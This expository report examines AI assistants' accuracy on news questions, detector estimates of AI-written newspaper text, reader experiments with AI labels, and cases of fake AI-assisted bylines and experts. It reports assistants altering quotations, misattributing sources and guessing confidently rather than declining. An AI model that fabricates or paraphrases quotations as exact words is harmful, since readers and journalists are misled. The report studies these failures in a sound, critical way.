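The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the study behind the toolkit, is one of the largest counts of errors. In it, 22 public broadcasters from 18 countries put the same 30 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. The questions came from the broadcasters' audiences and ranged from "Where is Elon Musk from?" to "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" The broadcasters used the free versions, as most of the public would, and collected the answers in late May and early June 2025. They began each question by asking the assistant to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible.

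Journalists at the broadcasters then graded 2,709 answers on accuracy, sourcing, context, whether the answer kept opinion apart from fact, and whether it added a slant that the source lacked. They rated each point as having no issues, some issues or significant issues. They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers, and at least one issue of either level in 81%. Significant issues were most common in sourcing (31% of answers), followed by accuracy (20%) and context (14%).

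| Assistant | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
| All four | 45% | 31% |

Gemini raises the average a lot. Across the other three assistants, about 34% of answers had a significant issue. But all four were similarly accurate, with significant accuracy issues in 18% to 22% of their answers. Someone who switched from Gemini to Perplexity would therefore have got much better references but about as many false statements.

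An answer has a sourcing issue if the cited page does not support the claim, or if the assistant gives no source or one that nobody can verify. The answer can still be true, so a person who only wants the fact can care less about sourcing than about accuracy. Sourcing matters a great deal to a reporter, because without a source she can't check the claim or refer a challenger to anyone else.

Results also varied widely between questions. Leaving sourcing aside, graders found significant issues in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup, 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, and 48% of answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war. The assistants did worst on fast-changing stories, detailed figures, and topics where the answer depended on who had said what. Reporters work on such stories every day. The request in the Poilievre case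 was for a politician's most recent public remarks, so it also concerned something recent and depended on exact attribution.

Outdated information was one of the most common errors. Weeks after Leo XIV's election, three of the assistants still named Francis as pope, and Copilot did so in an answer that also gave the date of Francis's death. Other errors were small shifts in meaning. Gemini told the BBC that a new British law would make it illegal to buy disposable vapes, when the law banned selling and supplying them. ChatGPT described the French politician Jordan Bardella as lacking "experience", when the source had suggested he lacked preparation. These answers get the names and topic right, so an editor checking only for plausibility would probably miss the errors.

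The assistants refused to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions (about 0.5%), a total that includes extra questions the broadcasters added on local issues. The refusal rate in the BBC's earlier study was 3%. The EBU also cites NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, which found that chatbots' non-response rate fell from 31% in August 2024 to zero a year later, as they began to search the web. Kalai and colleagues would expect this behaviour from models whose developers reward guessing. Users therefore can't treat the fact that an assistant answered as evidence that it found the answer.

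The graders were well placed to notice when an assistant misused their own reporting, but their employers were not neutral. The same report includes their demand for more control over AI companies' use of their content, which Hume would have counted as an interest. The graders also did not assess human-written answers to the same questions. Some newspaper explainers would surely fail on context too, so the 45% does not measure the extra harm done by using AI. Both problems affect the accuracy figure less, since a grader needs little judgement to see that an assistant has named a dead pope as the current one.

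### Quotations and their sources

The journalists graded 1,053 answers that contained a direct quotation, and 12% of these had significant issues with the accuracy of the quotations. The rate was 20% for Gemini, about 10% for ChatGPT and Perplexity combined, and 4% for Copilot, which quoted least often. An answer with several quotations may have only one wrong, so the share of quotations that were wrong is probably lower than these percentages.

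AI assistants also altered real quotations. The leader of the Unite union had said that its members could not afford "savage pay cuts" of up to £8,000 "with no mitigation". Perplexity quoted her as saying that they could not withstand "drastic pay reductions" of that size "without any compensation". It seems to have paraphrased her and kept the quotation marks. In another answer, Perplexity changed the meaning as well. The European Parliament had said that the criteria for Turkey's EU membership "are not up for negotiation", but in Perplexity's version they "remain unmet", which turns a statement of the Parliament's position into a judgement on Turkey.

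These rates are far worse than Claude Opus 5's perfect score in the test by Zhang and colleagues, but the two studies differ in the task as well as the model. Zhang and colleagues gave the model the text, whereas the assistants in the broadcasters' audit had to find a source and then copy from it. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the gap a newer model would close if a reporter gave it the same kind of search.

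One answer in the audit had several sourcing problems. Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute. Gemini cited a satirical Radio France segment called "Charline Explodes the Facts" and presented a joke from it as fact. It added words to a quotation from the segment, and its link led to an unrelated video from a British newspaper. It also claimed that the gesture was part of Musk's appeals to white supremacists, citing a Wikipedia page. That page attributed the claim to "some media outlets" and referred to a Le Monde article, so a reader would have had to get past a paywall to find out who originally made the accusation.

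### What has changed since mid-2025

During the audit, ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o and Gemini ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. OpenAI and Google have since replaced both models. The EBU does not seem to have repeated the audit, although its members wanted to continue it on a rolling basis, according to the German broadcaster DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. In July 2026 the EBU was still quoting the 2025 figures at a United Nations meeting in Geneva, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

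The best evidence of a trend is a comparison between two rounds of BBC data, covering 362 answers from December 2024 and 237 from the 2025 audit. The share with any significant issue fell from 51% to 37%, too large a drop to attribute to chance. The share with significant accuracy issues fell from 31% to 25%, which could easily be chance in samples of this size. Gemini improved most on accuracy, with its share falling from 46% to 25%. ChatGPT's accuracy did not improve, which is unsurprising because the BBC tested GPT-4o both times. The BBC mostly used paid versions in the first round, so the free products of mid-2025 did at least as well as the mostly paid ones of six months earlier.

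Newer systems did better on a different task in an August 2026 test. NPR, the American public radio network, and NewsGuard tested six chatbots and four search engines with 30 questions they wrote around false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). Every chatbot caught the falsehood in a question about why Ukraine had bombed a thousand-year-old monastery in Kyiv, which Russia had in fact shelled. NPR's Huo (2026), in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*, reported that the chatbots mostly debunked the false stories and were less likely than search engines to repeat them uncritically. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse.

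That result is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether chatbots have become more accurate with quotations. A chatbot can reject well-known propaganda because journalists have already written about it. No article had explained that Poilievre did not call the defectors turncoats, so a tool would have had to check the speech itself. Lack of access to sources limits newer models too, since the chatbot errors in Quebec that Global News reported date from autumn 2026.

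The summaries that did worse in the NPR test also have the larger audience. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) describes a nine-country survey by the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford. In the previous week, 57% of respondents had seen or used AI answers in search results. In the six countries the institute has surveyed since 2024, only 9% said they used AI for news.

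### How much newspaper text AI writes

To estimate how often journalists use AI output, Russell and colleagues collected 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers had published online between June and September 2025. They ran each through Pangram, a commercial program that estimates from the wording whether AI wrote a text. Pangram labelled 5.2% of the articles AI-generated and another 3.9% mixed, meaning that it attributed some passages to AI and others to people. The widely repeated figure of 9% comes from these labels.

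Two of the researchers, Bradley Emi and Max Spero, built Pangram, so its error rates need outside confirmation. The company estimates that Pangram wrongly flags about one human-written news article in 100,000, while an independent test by Jabarian and Imas found eight in 10,000. Russell and colleagues ran Pangram on 5,029 opinion pieces from before December 2022, when hardly anyone could have used ChatGPT, and it flagged five. Even at that rate, the highest of the three, only about 190 of the roughly 17,000 flagged articles would be false alarms.

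Less is known about the AI text that Pangram misses. The researchers compared Pangram with another detector, GPTZero, on 1,000 articles. GPTZero gave the same label to 98.4% of the articles Pangram had labeled human and 78.4% of those Pangram had labeled AI-generated. If GPTZero were right wherever the two differed, and the sample were typical, the overall share would still be about 8.6%. But both programs could miss the same texts. Machine translation also lowered Pangram's scores, so Pangram may miss AI articles that a newspaper has translated.

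The rate varies so much that the national average of 9% describes few newspapers. Pangram flagged 9.3% of articles at papers with a circulation below 100,000, but only 1.7% at larger ones. The rate was 8% for articles in English and 31% for those in other languages, most of them Spanish. The study's translation tests suggest that machine translation is unlikely to be the main reason for this gap. The rate was under 1% at the newspaper group Hearst and above 15% at Boone Newsmedia. Advance Publications, which labels its AI weather reports, used AI in 81% of its weather coverage. The kind of paper and article therefore gives a reader a better estimate of AI use than the national average does.

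Pangram flagged 1.8% of news articles and 2.9% of opinion pieces in The New York Times that summer. At the Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal combined, opinion pieces were 6.4 times as likely to be flagged as other articles. The writers of the flagged opinion pieces were mostly outside contributors such as politicians and executives. The detector hardly ever flagged regular columnists' work.

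But a detector recognises only how a text is written, and the risk to readers depends on where its facts came from. If a reporter writes an article herself and pastes in one sentence from a chatbot, as seems to have happened in the Poilievre case, the detector will probably label the article human-written. If she reports a story thoroughly and asks a chatbot to tidy the prose, the detector may label the article mixed or AI-generated although every fact is hers. Russell and colleagues found an article in the Calexico Chronicle, a local California paper, that Pangram had labelled human-written but that contained an apparently AI-generated quotation. The person quoted had probably sent it to the reporter, who may not have known how it was written.

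So the scan overstates one kind of AI use and largely misses another. The 9% is a good estimate of how much newspaper prose AI helped to write in the summer of 2025, but a poor estimate of how many articles contain an unchecked claim from AI, and the true number could be higher or lower. AI News Audit's *Updates* (2026) reports that the research team has since added articles published up to 12 June 2026 and rescored everything with a newer version of the detector, but it gives no overall share for the new articles.

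### How often newspapers say so

Russell and colleagues read 200 flagged articles and found seven disclosures, so the true share of flagged articles with a disclosure could be anywhere from about 2% to 7%. In an earlier count of 100 articles, they had found five. Some of the nondisclosure is defensible, since AI may have only corrected the grammar in some of the mixed articles, and few people would want a notice about that. Of the few newspapers with a public policy on AI, 12 allowed it under certain conditions and two banned it.

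This low rate can be consistent with the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey, in which 24% of respondents said they had seen a label in the past week saying that AI had made some content, because people read many articles. If 9.1% of articles involve AI and 3.5% of those disclose it, about one article in 310 carries a disclosure, and someone who reads 50 articles a week has roughly a 15% chance of seeing at least one. The survey also covered other countries and a later year.

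### What journalists do and what readers think they do

Surveys of journalists give much higher figures for AI use than detectors do. A 2025 survey by Radcliffe, cited by Russell and colleagues, found that over half of journalists used AI to edit their work and about a third used it to generate text. In the newspaper scan, only 1,453 of 34,608 bylined writers, or 4%, had at least one flagged article. The groups differ, and a journalist who has generated a paragraph once counts as a user in a survey. Light editing may also leave too little trace to detect. Neither survey category covers looking something up, which is what the Times reporter did.

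A few journalists account for a lot of output. Waugh (2026), in *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter*, found that a single writer published at least 52 articles on the business site Quartz on 8 October 2026. Most of the site's AI-assisted articles were rewrites of other outlets' work. In an eight-hour day, 52 articles leave about nine minutes for each, including choosing a subject and producing the text. At that speed, a writer probably could not open the sources of every claim. A survey of whether journalists use AI would count this writer the same as a colleague who uses it to check spelling.

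The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) surveyed people in Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the UK and the US. According to MediaPost, a majority of respondents assumed that newsrooms were using AI, but just 33% thought that journalists often or always checked what it produced before publishing it. The figure was 57% among people who strongly trust the news and 19% among those who distrust it. Nobody has measured how often journalists do check, so we can't tell which group is closer to the truth.

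These beliefs affect whether it is rational for a reader to accept what she reads. If she thinks that newsrooms use AI and seldom check its output, that belief gives her some reason to doubt even an article with no AI label. It can still be rational for her to believe most of the article, since most claims in most newspapers are true.

Surveys also ask whether people are comfortable with AI in the news, as distinct from whether they think it is accurate. In 2025, 12% were comfortable with news made entirely by AI and 62% with news made entirely by people, according to *What the public wants*. The figure for fully AI-made news was again 12% in the 2026 survey, according to Abu-Fadel (2026) in *AI information gateway use grows, but audiences still reject AI-made news*. People who get their news directly from AI are more at ease with it. Simon reports that in the same survey, 72% of people who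 used AI for news trusted the answers, although only 21% of AI users gave greater reliability as a reason for using it. The Reuters Institute's other large 2026 survey found lower trust, at 44% of active users, and found that only 4% regularly click through to the original sources, according to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*.

The Pew Research Center found that about half of American adults who get news from chatbots at least sometimes see news there that they think is inaccurate, and that a third find it hard to tell what is true. These figures are weak evidence of the real error rate, because people notice errors that clash with something they know. An invented quotation that sounds like the speaker doesn't clash with anything they know, and few users open the source to check.

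### The error rate after human checking

A newspaper reader most needs to know how many AI-derived claims are still false when they reach print. The broadcasters' audit doesn't measure this, because it covers the raw answers that free assistants give the public. A reporter might get better answers by paying for a stronger model and giving it the documents, or worse ones by asking for the exact words of last week's speech. She can also discard false claims before publication, so how many she catches matters as much as how accurate the tool is.

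Russell and colleagues came closest to measuring errors in published articles. They read 100 articles that Pangram had labelled AI-generated and 100 it had labelled human-written, and found at least one hallucinated claim in 41% of those labelled AI-generated and 5% of the others. The typical errors were invented quotations, wrong statistics and misdated events. Newspapers had published all of these articles, so the errors remained after whatever checking took place. The researchers conclude that people are not correcting AI's errors.

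The 41% is a reason for concern about such articles, but it isn't the error rate after human checking, because nobody knows whether a person checked any of them. The total could be 41% even if editors had caught nearly every error in half the articles and published the other half unread. The sample also left out mixed articles, in which a journalist had visibly done some of the writing and which are probably closer to how a careful newsroom works. AI-generated articles also appear more often in small papers, which have fewer editors and might make more mistakes with or without AI, so AI may not account for the whole gap.

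Both figures are also rates per article, but a reader usually wants to know about one claim. Suppose that each article makes ten checkable claims and that errors occur independently. Then if 41% of articles contain an error, about 5% of claims are false, and if 5% of articles do, about 0.5% are. The rates per claim are higher if errors cluster in bad articles. They are also higher if the reviewers missed errors that no public source could reveal, such as an invented remark from a private interview. The figure for human-written articles rests on five cases, so the true rate could plausibly be as low as 2% or as high as 11%.

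Even so, these numbers are better than a guess. On the ten-claim assumption, and excluding mixed articles, a claim in an American newspaper article of unknown origin would be about 99% likely to be true. That supports ordinary readers who believe what they read without investigating. But fully AI-generated articles would account for roughly a third of the articles with a hallucinated claim, though they make up only about one in 18 articles, again excluding mixed ones.

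Measuring the effect of checking requires seeing the same claims before and after they are checked. Russell and colleagues recommend that reporters log their use of AI as they write, mainly to make disclosure more informative. Such logs would also let a newspaper count how many false items its tools supplied and how many its reporters caught, and see whether the reporters had opened the source or only read the AI's text. Outsiders could measure part of this without a newsroom's help by checking several hundred printed quotations from public speeches against the recordings, whether or not anyone suspects AI was involved.

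## Experiments with readers and journalists

Most readers of an AI-assisted newspaper article don't know that AI was involved, so their reactions can't show what they would have believed if they had known. Experimenters can find out by giving two groups the same text and telling only one group about the AI. Any difference in belief must then come from being told.

### What a label does to belief

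*People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments. In the first, nearly 2,000 Americans each rated 16 headlines, laid out like Facebook posts, on a six-point scale from "certainly false" to "certainly true". Half the headlines were true and half false, and ChatGPT had written half of each kind. The label "Generated by Artificial Intelligence" lowered the ratings of ChatGPT's headlines by 0.21 points. The drop was about the same for true and false headlines, and nearly as large for journalists' headlines that wrongly carried the label. Participants who saw no labels rated ChatGPT's versions slightly more accurate than the journalists' originals, so bad writing did not cause the drop. A label that called a headline false had about three times the effect, so participants did not equate AI with falsehood.

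These participants had signed up for paid online surveys, so they may not be typical. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) used a panel that a survey company had recruited at random from British addresses. In mid-2024, 3,861 people read an article styled like the BBC's website about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. For half of them, the article ended with a notice that ChatGPT had generated it. The notice lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale and slightly reduced interest in the policy. It had no detectable effect on support for the policy or on worry about misinformation.

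Wang and colleagues also gave half the participants a short explanation of generative AI beforehand. They expected this to make the label more damaging, but it made the label less damaging. Their figures imply a drop of about 0.24 points without the explanation and 0.08 with it. The drop may therefore shrink as people get used to AI. The experiment used only one article, so it can't show whether readers would treat true and false claims differently.

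*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) describes an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read AI-written messages about policies such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants were told that an expert AI model had written the message, some that a human policy expert had, and some were told nothing about the author. The messages shifted opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average. Participants believed the labels, but the labels changed neither the shift in opinion nor how accurate the messages seemed. Calling the AI an "expert" may have made participants trust it more. Readers can also judge an argument for a policy themselves, whereas they have to take a quotation on trust.

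In an experiment reported in *Visible sources and invisible risks* (Lin and Zhang, 2026), 433 people in China rated the credibility of eight posts about food safety and disease in spring 2024. The posts were in the style of the social network Weibo. Four were accurate and four repeated rumours that experts had debunked. GPT-4 had written all eight, and a red notice disclosing this appeared on some of them at random. The notice lowered the credibility of accurate posts by 0.21 points on a five-point scale and raised that of false posts by about 0.71. Participants rated the accurate posts about 0.84 points above the false ones without the notice, but rated both about the same with it.

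Lin and Zhang suggest that the label made false claims seem objective and good explanations seem cold. Readers may also have been fairly sensible. People judge a health post partly by its style, taking an overexcited post as the work of a crank and a measured one as the work of an expert. If a machine wrote both, the style no longer shows which kind of person wrote the post, so the ratings should move closer together, though not become equal, because readers could still judge the claims themselves. The researchers had also chosen false posts that people found hard to believe, which left more room for ratings to rise than to fall. Eight posts are too few to establish such an odd result, and Altay and Gilardi saw nothing like it in a larger sample.

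### What readers take the label to mean

Altay and Gilardi's second experiment, with about 3,000 Americans and Britons in March 2024, tested how readers interpret "AI-generated". One group saw the label without a definition. Three other groups first read one of three definitions: AI had polished a journalist's text, AI had written a first draft from sources that a journalist supplied, or AI had chosen the topic and written everything. The label lowered ratings of accuracy and willingness to share by an average of 0.10 points without a definition and 0.08 points with the last definition. With either of the other two, the drop was too small to detect. So readers seem to assume that an "AI-generated" article had no human author, unless told otherwise.

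Readers judge AI-assisted writing differently depending on where it appears. Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins (2026), in *The AI penalty and disclosure paradox*, analysed answers from 547 people who had read a work email or a social media post in which someone called JT praised remote work. Participants then learned that JT had written it alone, had used an AI tool to refine it, or had left the writing to the tool without oversight. On a seven-point scale, they rated JT's trustworthiness at about 5.6, 5.1 and 4.1 respectively. AI assistance lowered JT's rating by 0.8 points on social media but made no significant difference in the email.

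Small changes in the wording of an AI label affect how credible people find a message. Florida State University's *New Research on the Effects of AI Disclosure* describes an experiment in which 415 participants read a short item about a fashion trend. They rated its credibility on a seven-point scale at 3.9 when it was labeled "AI-generated", 4.4 when it was labeled "AI-assisted" and 5.0 when it was labeled "AI-influenced". Every participant saw one of these labels, so the experiment can't show whether "AI-influenced" lowers credibility compared with no label.

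The table gives the main results as percentages of each scale's range so that they can be compared. It includes an American experiment by Toff and Simon, who used real AI-generated journalism. According to Altay and Gilardi's summary, readers found the labelled articles less trustworthy, but not less accurate or fair.

| Experiment | What participants judged | Change with an AI label |
|---|---|---|
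| Altay and Gilardi, 2023 | Accuracy of headlines | −4% |
| Altay and Gilardi, 2024 | Accuracy of headlines | −2% |
| Toff and Simon | Trustworthiness of articles | −4% |
| Wang and colleagues | Accuracy of one article | −4% |
| Lin and Zhang | Credibility of true posts | −5% |
| Lin and Zhang | Credibility of false posts | +18% |
| Sahebi and colleagues | Trustworthiness of a person who used AI to help | −8% |
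| Sahebi and colleagues | Trustworthiness of a person who left it all to AI | −24% |

The last row probably stands out because participants were rating a person. Someone who sends an opinion that a machine wrote without oversight gives a false impression of themselves, even if the opinion is sound.

### How far belief should fall

Altay and Gilardi, and Wang and colleagues, worry that labels lower belief in accurate text. But a label does not tell a reader which of the labelled items are false, so if she has nothing else to go on, she has to lower her belief in all of them or in none. Losing a little belief in true headlines is therefore reasonable if the size of the drop matches how much less accurate the labelled text tends to be.

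If each article contains ten claims, as assumed earlier, the newspaper scan by Russell and colleagues implies that about 5% of claims in AI-generated articles were false, against 0.5% in human-written ones. A reader who takes "AI-generated" literally therefore has reason to lower her confidence in an ordinary claim by four or five percentage points. The drops in the experiments on news text were about that size, though ratings on a six-point scale are not probabilities. Altay and Gilardi call it unrealistic to assume full automation, but in the newspaper scan, Pangram classified more than half of the articles in which it detected AI as AI-generated rather than mixed. Newspapers that disclose AI use may be more careful than those that don't, which would justify a smaller drop.

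If a journalist has properly checked the text, an AI label should hardly lower readers' belief in it. Belief fell only a little among Altay and Gilardi's participants when they read that AI had only polished or drafted an article. Overall, readers respond to labels more sensibly than the worry about AI aversion suggests. Their main error is to assume the worst when a label doesn't explain how the newsroom used AI, and a publisher can correct that by adding a sentence of explanation.

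It can also be a mistake not to lower belief. If the Carney article had carried a notice that an AI tool had supplied the quotation, a reader who believed the words as firmly as before would have ignored the best available reason to doubt them. But lowering her belief by the usual amount wouldn't have helped much, because someone who goes from 98% to 94% confident in a quotation still believes it and will still repeat it. One person checking a false quotation does much more to stop it than a small drop in everyone's belief.

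### Keeping track of where a claim came from

A label affects only people who notice it, and it affects what they say later only if they remember which claim it was on. Psychologists call memory of where one learned something *source memory*. The labelling experiments give some evidence of how people start to lose track of a claim's source.

Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026), in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust*, had 40 people read short news articles with notices about AI at the top, and told them to read the notices first. Six later said they had missed or skipped the notices in at least one session. Sahebi and colleagues asked participants to say who wrote the text they had just read. Of those who had learned that JT wrote it alone, 4% answered wrongly, compared with 18% when JT had used AI and 22% when AI had done all the writing. Some of these people may only have confused "AI" with "partly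 AI". But anyone who forgot about the AI probably assumed that a person wrote the text, which Altay and Gilardi describe as the default when there is no label.

These failures also affect the measured size of the penalty. Prajod and colleagues dropped the six people from their analysis, so their results describe readers who saw the notices. Sahebi and colleagues excluded everyone who gave a wrong answer, but found the same pattern when they put those people back in. Outside a laboratory, nobody tells readers to read the notice first, so more of them will presumably miss it.

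Readers answered both questions soon after reading. Someone who repeats a claim a week later has had much longer to forget its source. Suppose, for illustration, that a fifth of people forget a claim's AI origin at each retelling. After three retellings, only about half of the hearers would still know it. This applies Hooper's calculation for reports to the warning. The claim itself might reach everyone intact, as the sentence about turncoats did after the tool produced it.

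It is hard to say whether it is still rational for someone to believe the claim after she has forgotten the warning. She no longer has that reason to doubt the claim, so the question is whether she ought to have it. A reporter ought to keep a note of where a quotation came from, but it would be harsh to expect the same of someone who repeats a headline at dinner.

Sahebi and colleagues also tested something close to hearing an AI's claim from a person. They asked participants how likely they would be to use JT's information in forming their own opinion. For the email, which carried JT's name in every case, the average was 5.55 out of 7 when JT had written alone, 5.46 when JT had used AI to help, and 4.23 when AI had written everything. This fits the idea that a person adds something by taking part in the work and answering for it. The participants knew what JT had done, but a newspaper reader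 can't learn that from a byline.

### Whether people check

Prajod and colleagues also measured whether disclosure makes people look at sources. Over three sessions, participants read twelve articles, each a short version of a mainstream news story that ChatGPT had either lightly edited or largely written. The first session had no notices about AI use. In the other two, about half the participants saw a one-line notice and the rest a detailed one. After each article, they could spend a token to see which news organisation's story it was based on. They did so for 31% of articles without a notice, 42% with the one-line notice and 46% with the detailed one. The increase was greatest for political articles that ChatGPT had lightly edited, from 29% without a notice to 64% with the detailed one.

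The order of the sessions makes these figures hard to interpret. Articles with notices always came later, and the researchers had told participants that tokens were limited. People who believe this tend to save tokens for later. Eight participants said they spent a token because they had reached the last article, and four because they wanted to see how the system worked. Some of the increase would probably have happened without any notices.

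When explaining why they checked, 22 of the 34 people in the analysis mentioned interest or curiosity and 19 mentioned trust, but only four mentioned the use of AI. People seem to look up what interests them more than what is likely to be wrong. The check was also weak, because a token revealed only the organisation's logo and the headline of its story, which would not have exposed an invented quotation.

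Journalists may be warier of computer-written news than their readers are. Altay and Gilardi describe a Dutch experiment in which van der Kaa and Krahmer showed people computer-generated news stories and attributed them either to a computer or to a person. Journalists rated the stories more favourably when they thought a person had written them, while other participants tended to do the opposite. But journalists who rate such stories harshly may still fail to catch their errors. The reporters who let the Sacramento Bee's merged sentence through were reviewing an article written by an AI tool.

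An experimenter could measure how many errors journalists catch by giving reporters AI summaries with known errors, the original recordings and a deadline. The experimenter would count the errors each reporter let through, the true items each one cut, and the times each opened a recording. Varying the number of errors would show whether people check less as tools improve. Prajod, Sahebi and their colleagues studied readers, not people who had to decide what to publish, so their experiments can't supply these figures.

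### The order of people and machines

When both a person and an AI tool have worked on an article, it matters which of them worked on it last. Phillips and Hahn (2025), in *Order Effects in Evidence Chains*, tested whether people understand that order can matter in a chain of evidence. They described hearsay that passed through two witnesses, one more reliable than the other, and then swapped the witnesses. They calculated the correct answer with Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, and the order made a difference in this chain.

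About 49% of participants wrongly concluded that the order had no effect, and only 25% picked the better order. The other 26% presumably picked the worse one, in which case those who thought order mattered did no better than chance. The abstract does not give the sample size, but the percentages are consistent with 61 participants. With a sample that small, the true share of correct answers could be between about 15% and 37%. The witnesses were human, but anyone judging an AI tool and an editor faces the same problem.

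In Prajod and colleagues' experiment, the one-line notice for lightly edited articles stated that an AI tool had added a layer of editing "just before it was published", which puts the AI last. The detailed notice stated that a journalist had reviewed, edited and approved everything before publication, which puts the person last. A reader who considered this order would prefer the detailed notice. But participants trusted the publisher more with the one-line notice (10.4 out of 15, against 9.8), and half of them would have subscribed, against a third with the detailed notice. This is what one would expect if readers notice that AI was involved but don't ask at what stage, though the comparison is only suggestive because each group had fewer than 20 people and the notices also differed in length and content.

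### The penalty for honesty

Sahebi and Formosa (2025), in *The AI-mediated communication dilemma*, argue that AI tends to lower people's trust in what others write online, and that this is sometimes justified. But recipients usually cannot tell which AI-assisted messages deserve less trust and which deserve as much as before. If they keep trusting as they did, they will sometimes be gullible, and if they trust everybody less, they will sometimes commit an *epistemic injustice*, which means wronging a person by giving their word less credit than it deserves. They might, for example, doubt an honest writer who used AI only to tidy her grammar.

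Sahebi and Formosa write about social media, where a reader often knows only the writer's name. The dilemma is weaker for a newspaper, which has a track record and can answer questions. It would be weaker everywhere if writers explained what they had used AI for, because readers could then tell those uses apart, but readers penalise writers who do this.

Sahebi and colleagues call this the *disclosure paradox*. Their participants rated the importance of disclosing AI use at 5.4 out of 7. Asked how they would react to a notice that someone had used AI to help write a text, they answered 4.2, just above neutral. Yet they had rated JT lower for using it. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the question was about help with writing, while the large drop in JT's ratings came from leaving everything to AI. In the email, using AI for help barely lowered JT's ratings.

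In Prajod and colleagues' experiment, 22 of the 34 participants said they preferred the detailed notice. But participants chose to subscribe in only 28% of decisions after a session with detailed notices, against 44% with one-line notices and 50% with none. The detailed notice also lowered trust in lifestyle articles, though not in political ones. Altay and Gilardi, with a much larger sample, found that an explanation removes the penalty. The results may differ because readers learned from Altay and Gilardi's milder definitions that AI had done less than they assumed, while the detailed notices may have led readers to think it had done more.

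Publishers that don't disclose AI use avoid the penalty. Altay and Gilardi found that labels on some headlines did not noticeably change how people rated the rest. A rational reader would allow for the possibility that an unlabeled article used AI, because newspapers rarely disclose it. On the illustrative figures used earlier, a claim would deserve about 97% confidence whether the newspaper said nothing about AI or used AI, checked the result carefully and said so. If readers reasoned this way, publishers would gain nothing by hiding their use of AI.

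A notice can also be false. The detailed notice on the articles that ChatGPT had largely written stated that human editors had reviewed the final version, but the researchers had used those articles without human edits, apart from cutting a paragraph where one ran too long. The participants could not have known this from the page. A promise of human review is itself testimony, and a careless publisher can print one as easily as a careful publisher can. If every publisher prints one, readers cannot use it to tell which articles someone has checked.

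*How AI disclosures in news help — and also hurt — trust with audiences*, from the journalism project Trusting News, describes notices that its partner newsrooms put on real stories. The promise of human review was true there, since a journalist had reviewed the AI-assisted text in every case. Readers could answer a survey about whether the notice made them more or less likely to trust the story, and as the title indicates, the effects went both ways. A rational reader who knew that a story had been properly checked would hardly have lowered her trust, but those who answered had only the newsroom's word that it had been.

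Toff and Simon found that most of the loss of trust disappeared when they listed the sources that the AI had used to write an article. Such a list can be wrong, as the broadcasters' audit of AI assistants showed, but readers can open the sources and check. For a quotation, the equivalent would be a link to the recording with the minute at which the words occur. A publisher could not supply that for words that it or a tool had invented.

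## Published errors and who was held responsible

Notices and promises of review require little of a publisher until something it printed turns out to be false. The British trade magazine Press Gazette keeps a running list of such cases, *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026), which had 33 entries in mid-October 2026. Who took the blame depended largely on where in the chain the error entered.

### Authors and experts who did not exist

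In May 2025 the technology magazine Wired published an article by a freelance writer named Margaux Blanchard. After Blanchard made an unusual request about payment, the editors re-examined the story and concluded that it was "an AI fabrication". They admitted that it had not been properly fact-checked or read by a senior editor, although first-time contributors' work should generally get both checks. Jacob Furedi, the editor of the publication Dispatch, had also received a suspicious pitch from Blanchard and told Press Gazette, whose reporters found that most of Blanchard's published stories described named people they could not trace online. Business Insider removed two first-person essays it had run under the name, looked into its other contributors, and ended up removing 38 essays.

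Blanchard's editors thought someone had vouched for every word, but the name did not lead to anyone they could hold responsible. Sparrow and Flenady call this a testimony gap. Business Insider blamed the contributor for misrepresenting their identity, while Wired mostly blamed itself for taking shortcuts.

A byline in one publication can also help an invented writer get published in others. An apparently AI-generated writer called Daniel Robson placed more than two dozen articles in Canadian outlets. Les Perreaux, who edits the magazine Policy Options, accepted one partly because other Canadian publications had already run the byline. He called this "a form of trust cascade in which publication itself becomes a credential." Each earlier article looked to him like a separate editor's judgement that Robson was real. But the Ottawa Citizen, which had published Robson three times, knew him only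 through his prompt and deferential emails, so its acceptance was hardly evidence that he existed. When Ilker Sezer, an editor at Türkiye Today, asked for a video call, Robson refused, and the evidence he sent for his story did not hold up when Sezer examined it.

The Port St. Joe Star, a Florida weekly, ran a column on the cost of the war in Iran under the byline Ervin Hoskins. The publisher, David Adlerstein, did not verify the author because the column came from PeaceVoice, a small think tank that regularly sent him material. Hoskins was one of seven fake bylines in an operation run from Iran, which used ChatGPT to refine its articles and placed almost 100 of them in about a dozen outlets. The case closely resembles Lackey's story of a man whose dependable friend sends him to an unreliable expert, because Adlerstein had good reason to trust PeaceVoice but none to trust Hoskins. OpenAI,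 which makes ChatGPT, uncovered the deception when it found the operation's accounts, and it banned them.

Some experts quoted in the news, like some authors, are invented. Waugh (2026), in *Prominent art therapist quoted by Vice, Forbes and others is AI-generated*, investigated "Dr Eleni Nicolaou", whom news outlets had quoted more than 30 times in a few months. She advised readers of Tom's Guide on sunlight and readers of Vice on which wall colour calms a dog. She described herself as an art therapist in Cyprus and the expert in residence at Davincified, a company that sells paint-by-numbers kits. Waugh found no trace of a practice, and every profile of her led back to Davincified. Links from news sites improve a company's ranking in search results, and Tobitt describes sellers of vapes and essay-writing services who seem to have used invented experts to get them.

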